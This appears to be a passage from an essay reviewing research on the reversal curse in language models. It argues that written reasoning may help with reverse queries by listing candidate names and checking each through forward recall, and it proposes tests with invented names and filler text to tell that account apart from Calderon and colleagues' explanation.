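Gekhman and colleagues did not test reverse queries separately, but the older explanations suggest a more specific way that reasoning could help with them. Suppose a model has learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and someone asks who directed the film. The model can list some directors, recall what each of them directed, and stop when a title matches. Each recall goes from name to film, the direction the model learned. This approximates the chain-rule calculation that recovers a name from what left-to-right training teaches. A model does not perform that calculation in a single step, but reasoning lets it work through the candidates.

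People were already using written reasoning as a remedy in September 2023. Commenters on LessWrong had GPT-4 list celebrities and their mothers before it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, and Allen-Zhu and Li reported a similar workaround that used the verse numbers of the Bible. Calderon and colleagues are therefore not quite right that earlier work had left this remedy unexplored, though they were the first of these to measure its effect across many models and facts.

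The directional and training-objective accounts both imply that the route should work, since on both accounts forward recall is intact and the model lacks only the name to start from. Grosse and colleagues' account implies it too, because a name the model has written enters the lower layers as input. The binding account explains why writing out the bridge entity helps with two-hop questions, where the model already has the name in some internal form. In a reverse query the name is missing, so on the binding account, too, the model needs a way to come up with candidates. None of the original papers predicted that models trained to reason would close most of the gap, but the route requires no assumptions beyond theirs.

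Calderon and colleagues favor a different explanation: reasoning helps a model locate a stored fact directly. Their evidence is that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but could not recall, and at most 20% of those it had not stored. But checking candidates would produce the same pattern, because they tested storage by asking for the second entity after the first, and a model needs this same forward recall to check a name.

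The two explanations make different predictions about names that a model is unlikely to generate. It can easily list famous actors, but it would probably not list Daphne Barrington, who appeared in a few dozen invented training sentences. If reasoning works by checking candidates, it should help little with questions about the invented people in Berglund and colleagues' first experiment. The filler text offers another test, because repeating "Let me think." gives the model more positions at which to compute but no names to check. If filler alone closed most of the gap on reverse queries, checking candidates could not be the main reason that reasoning helps.
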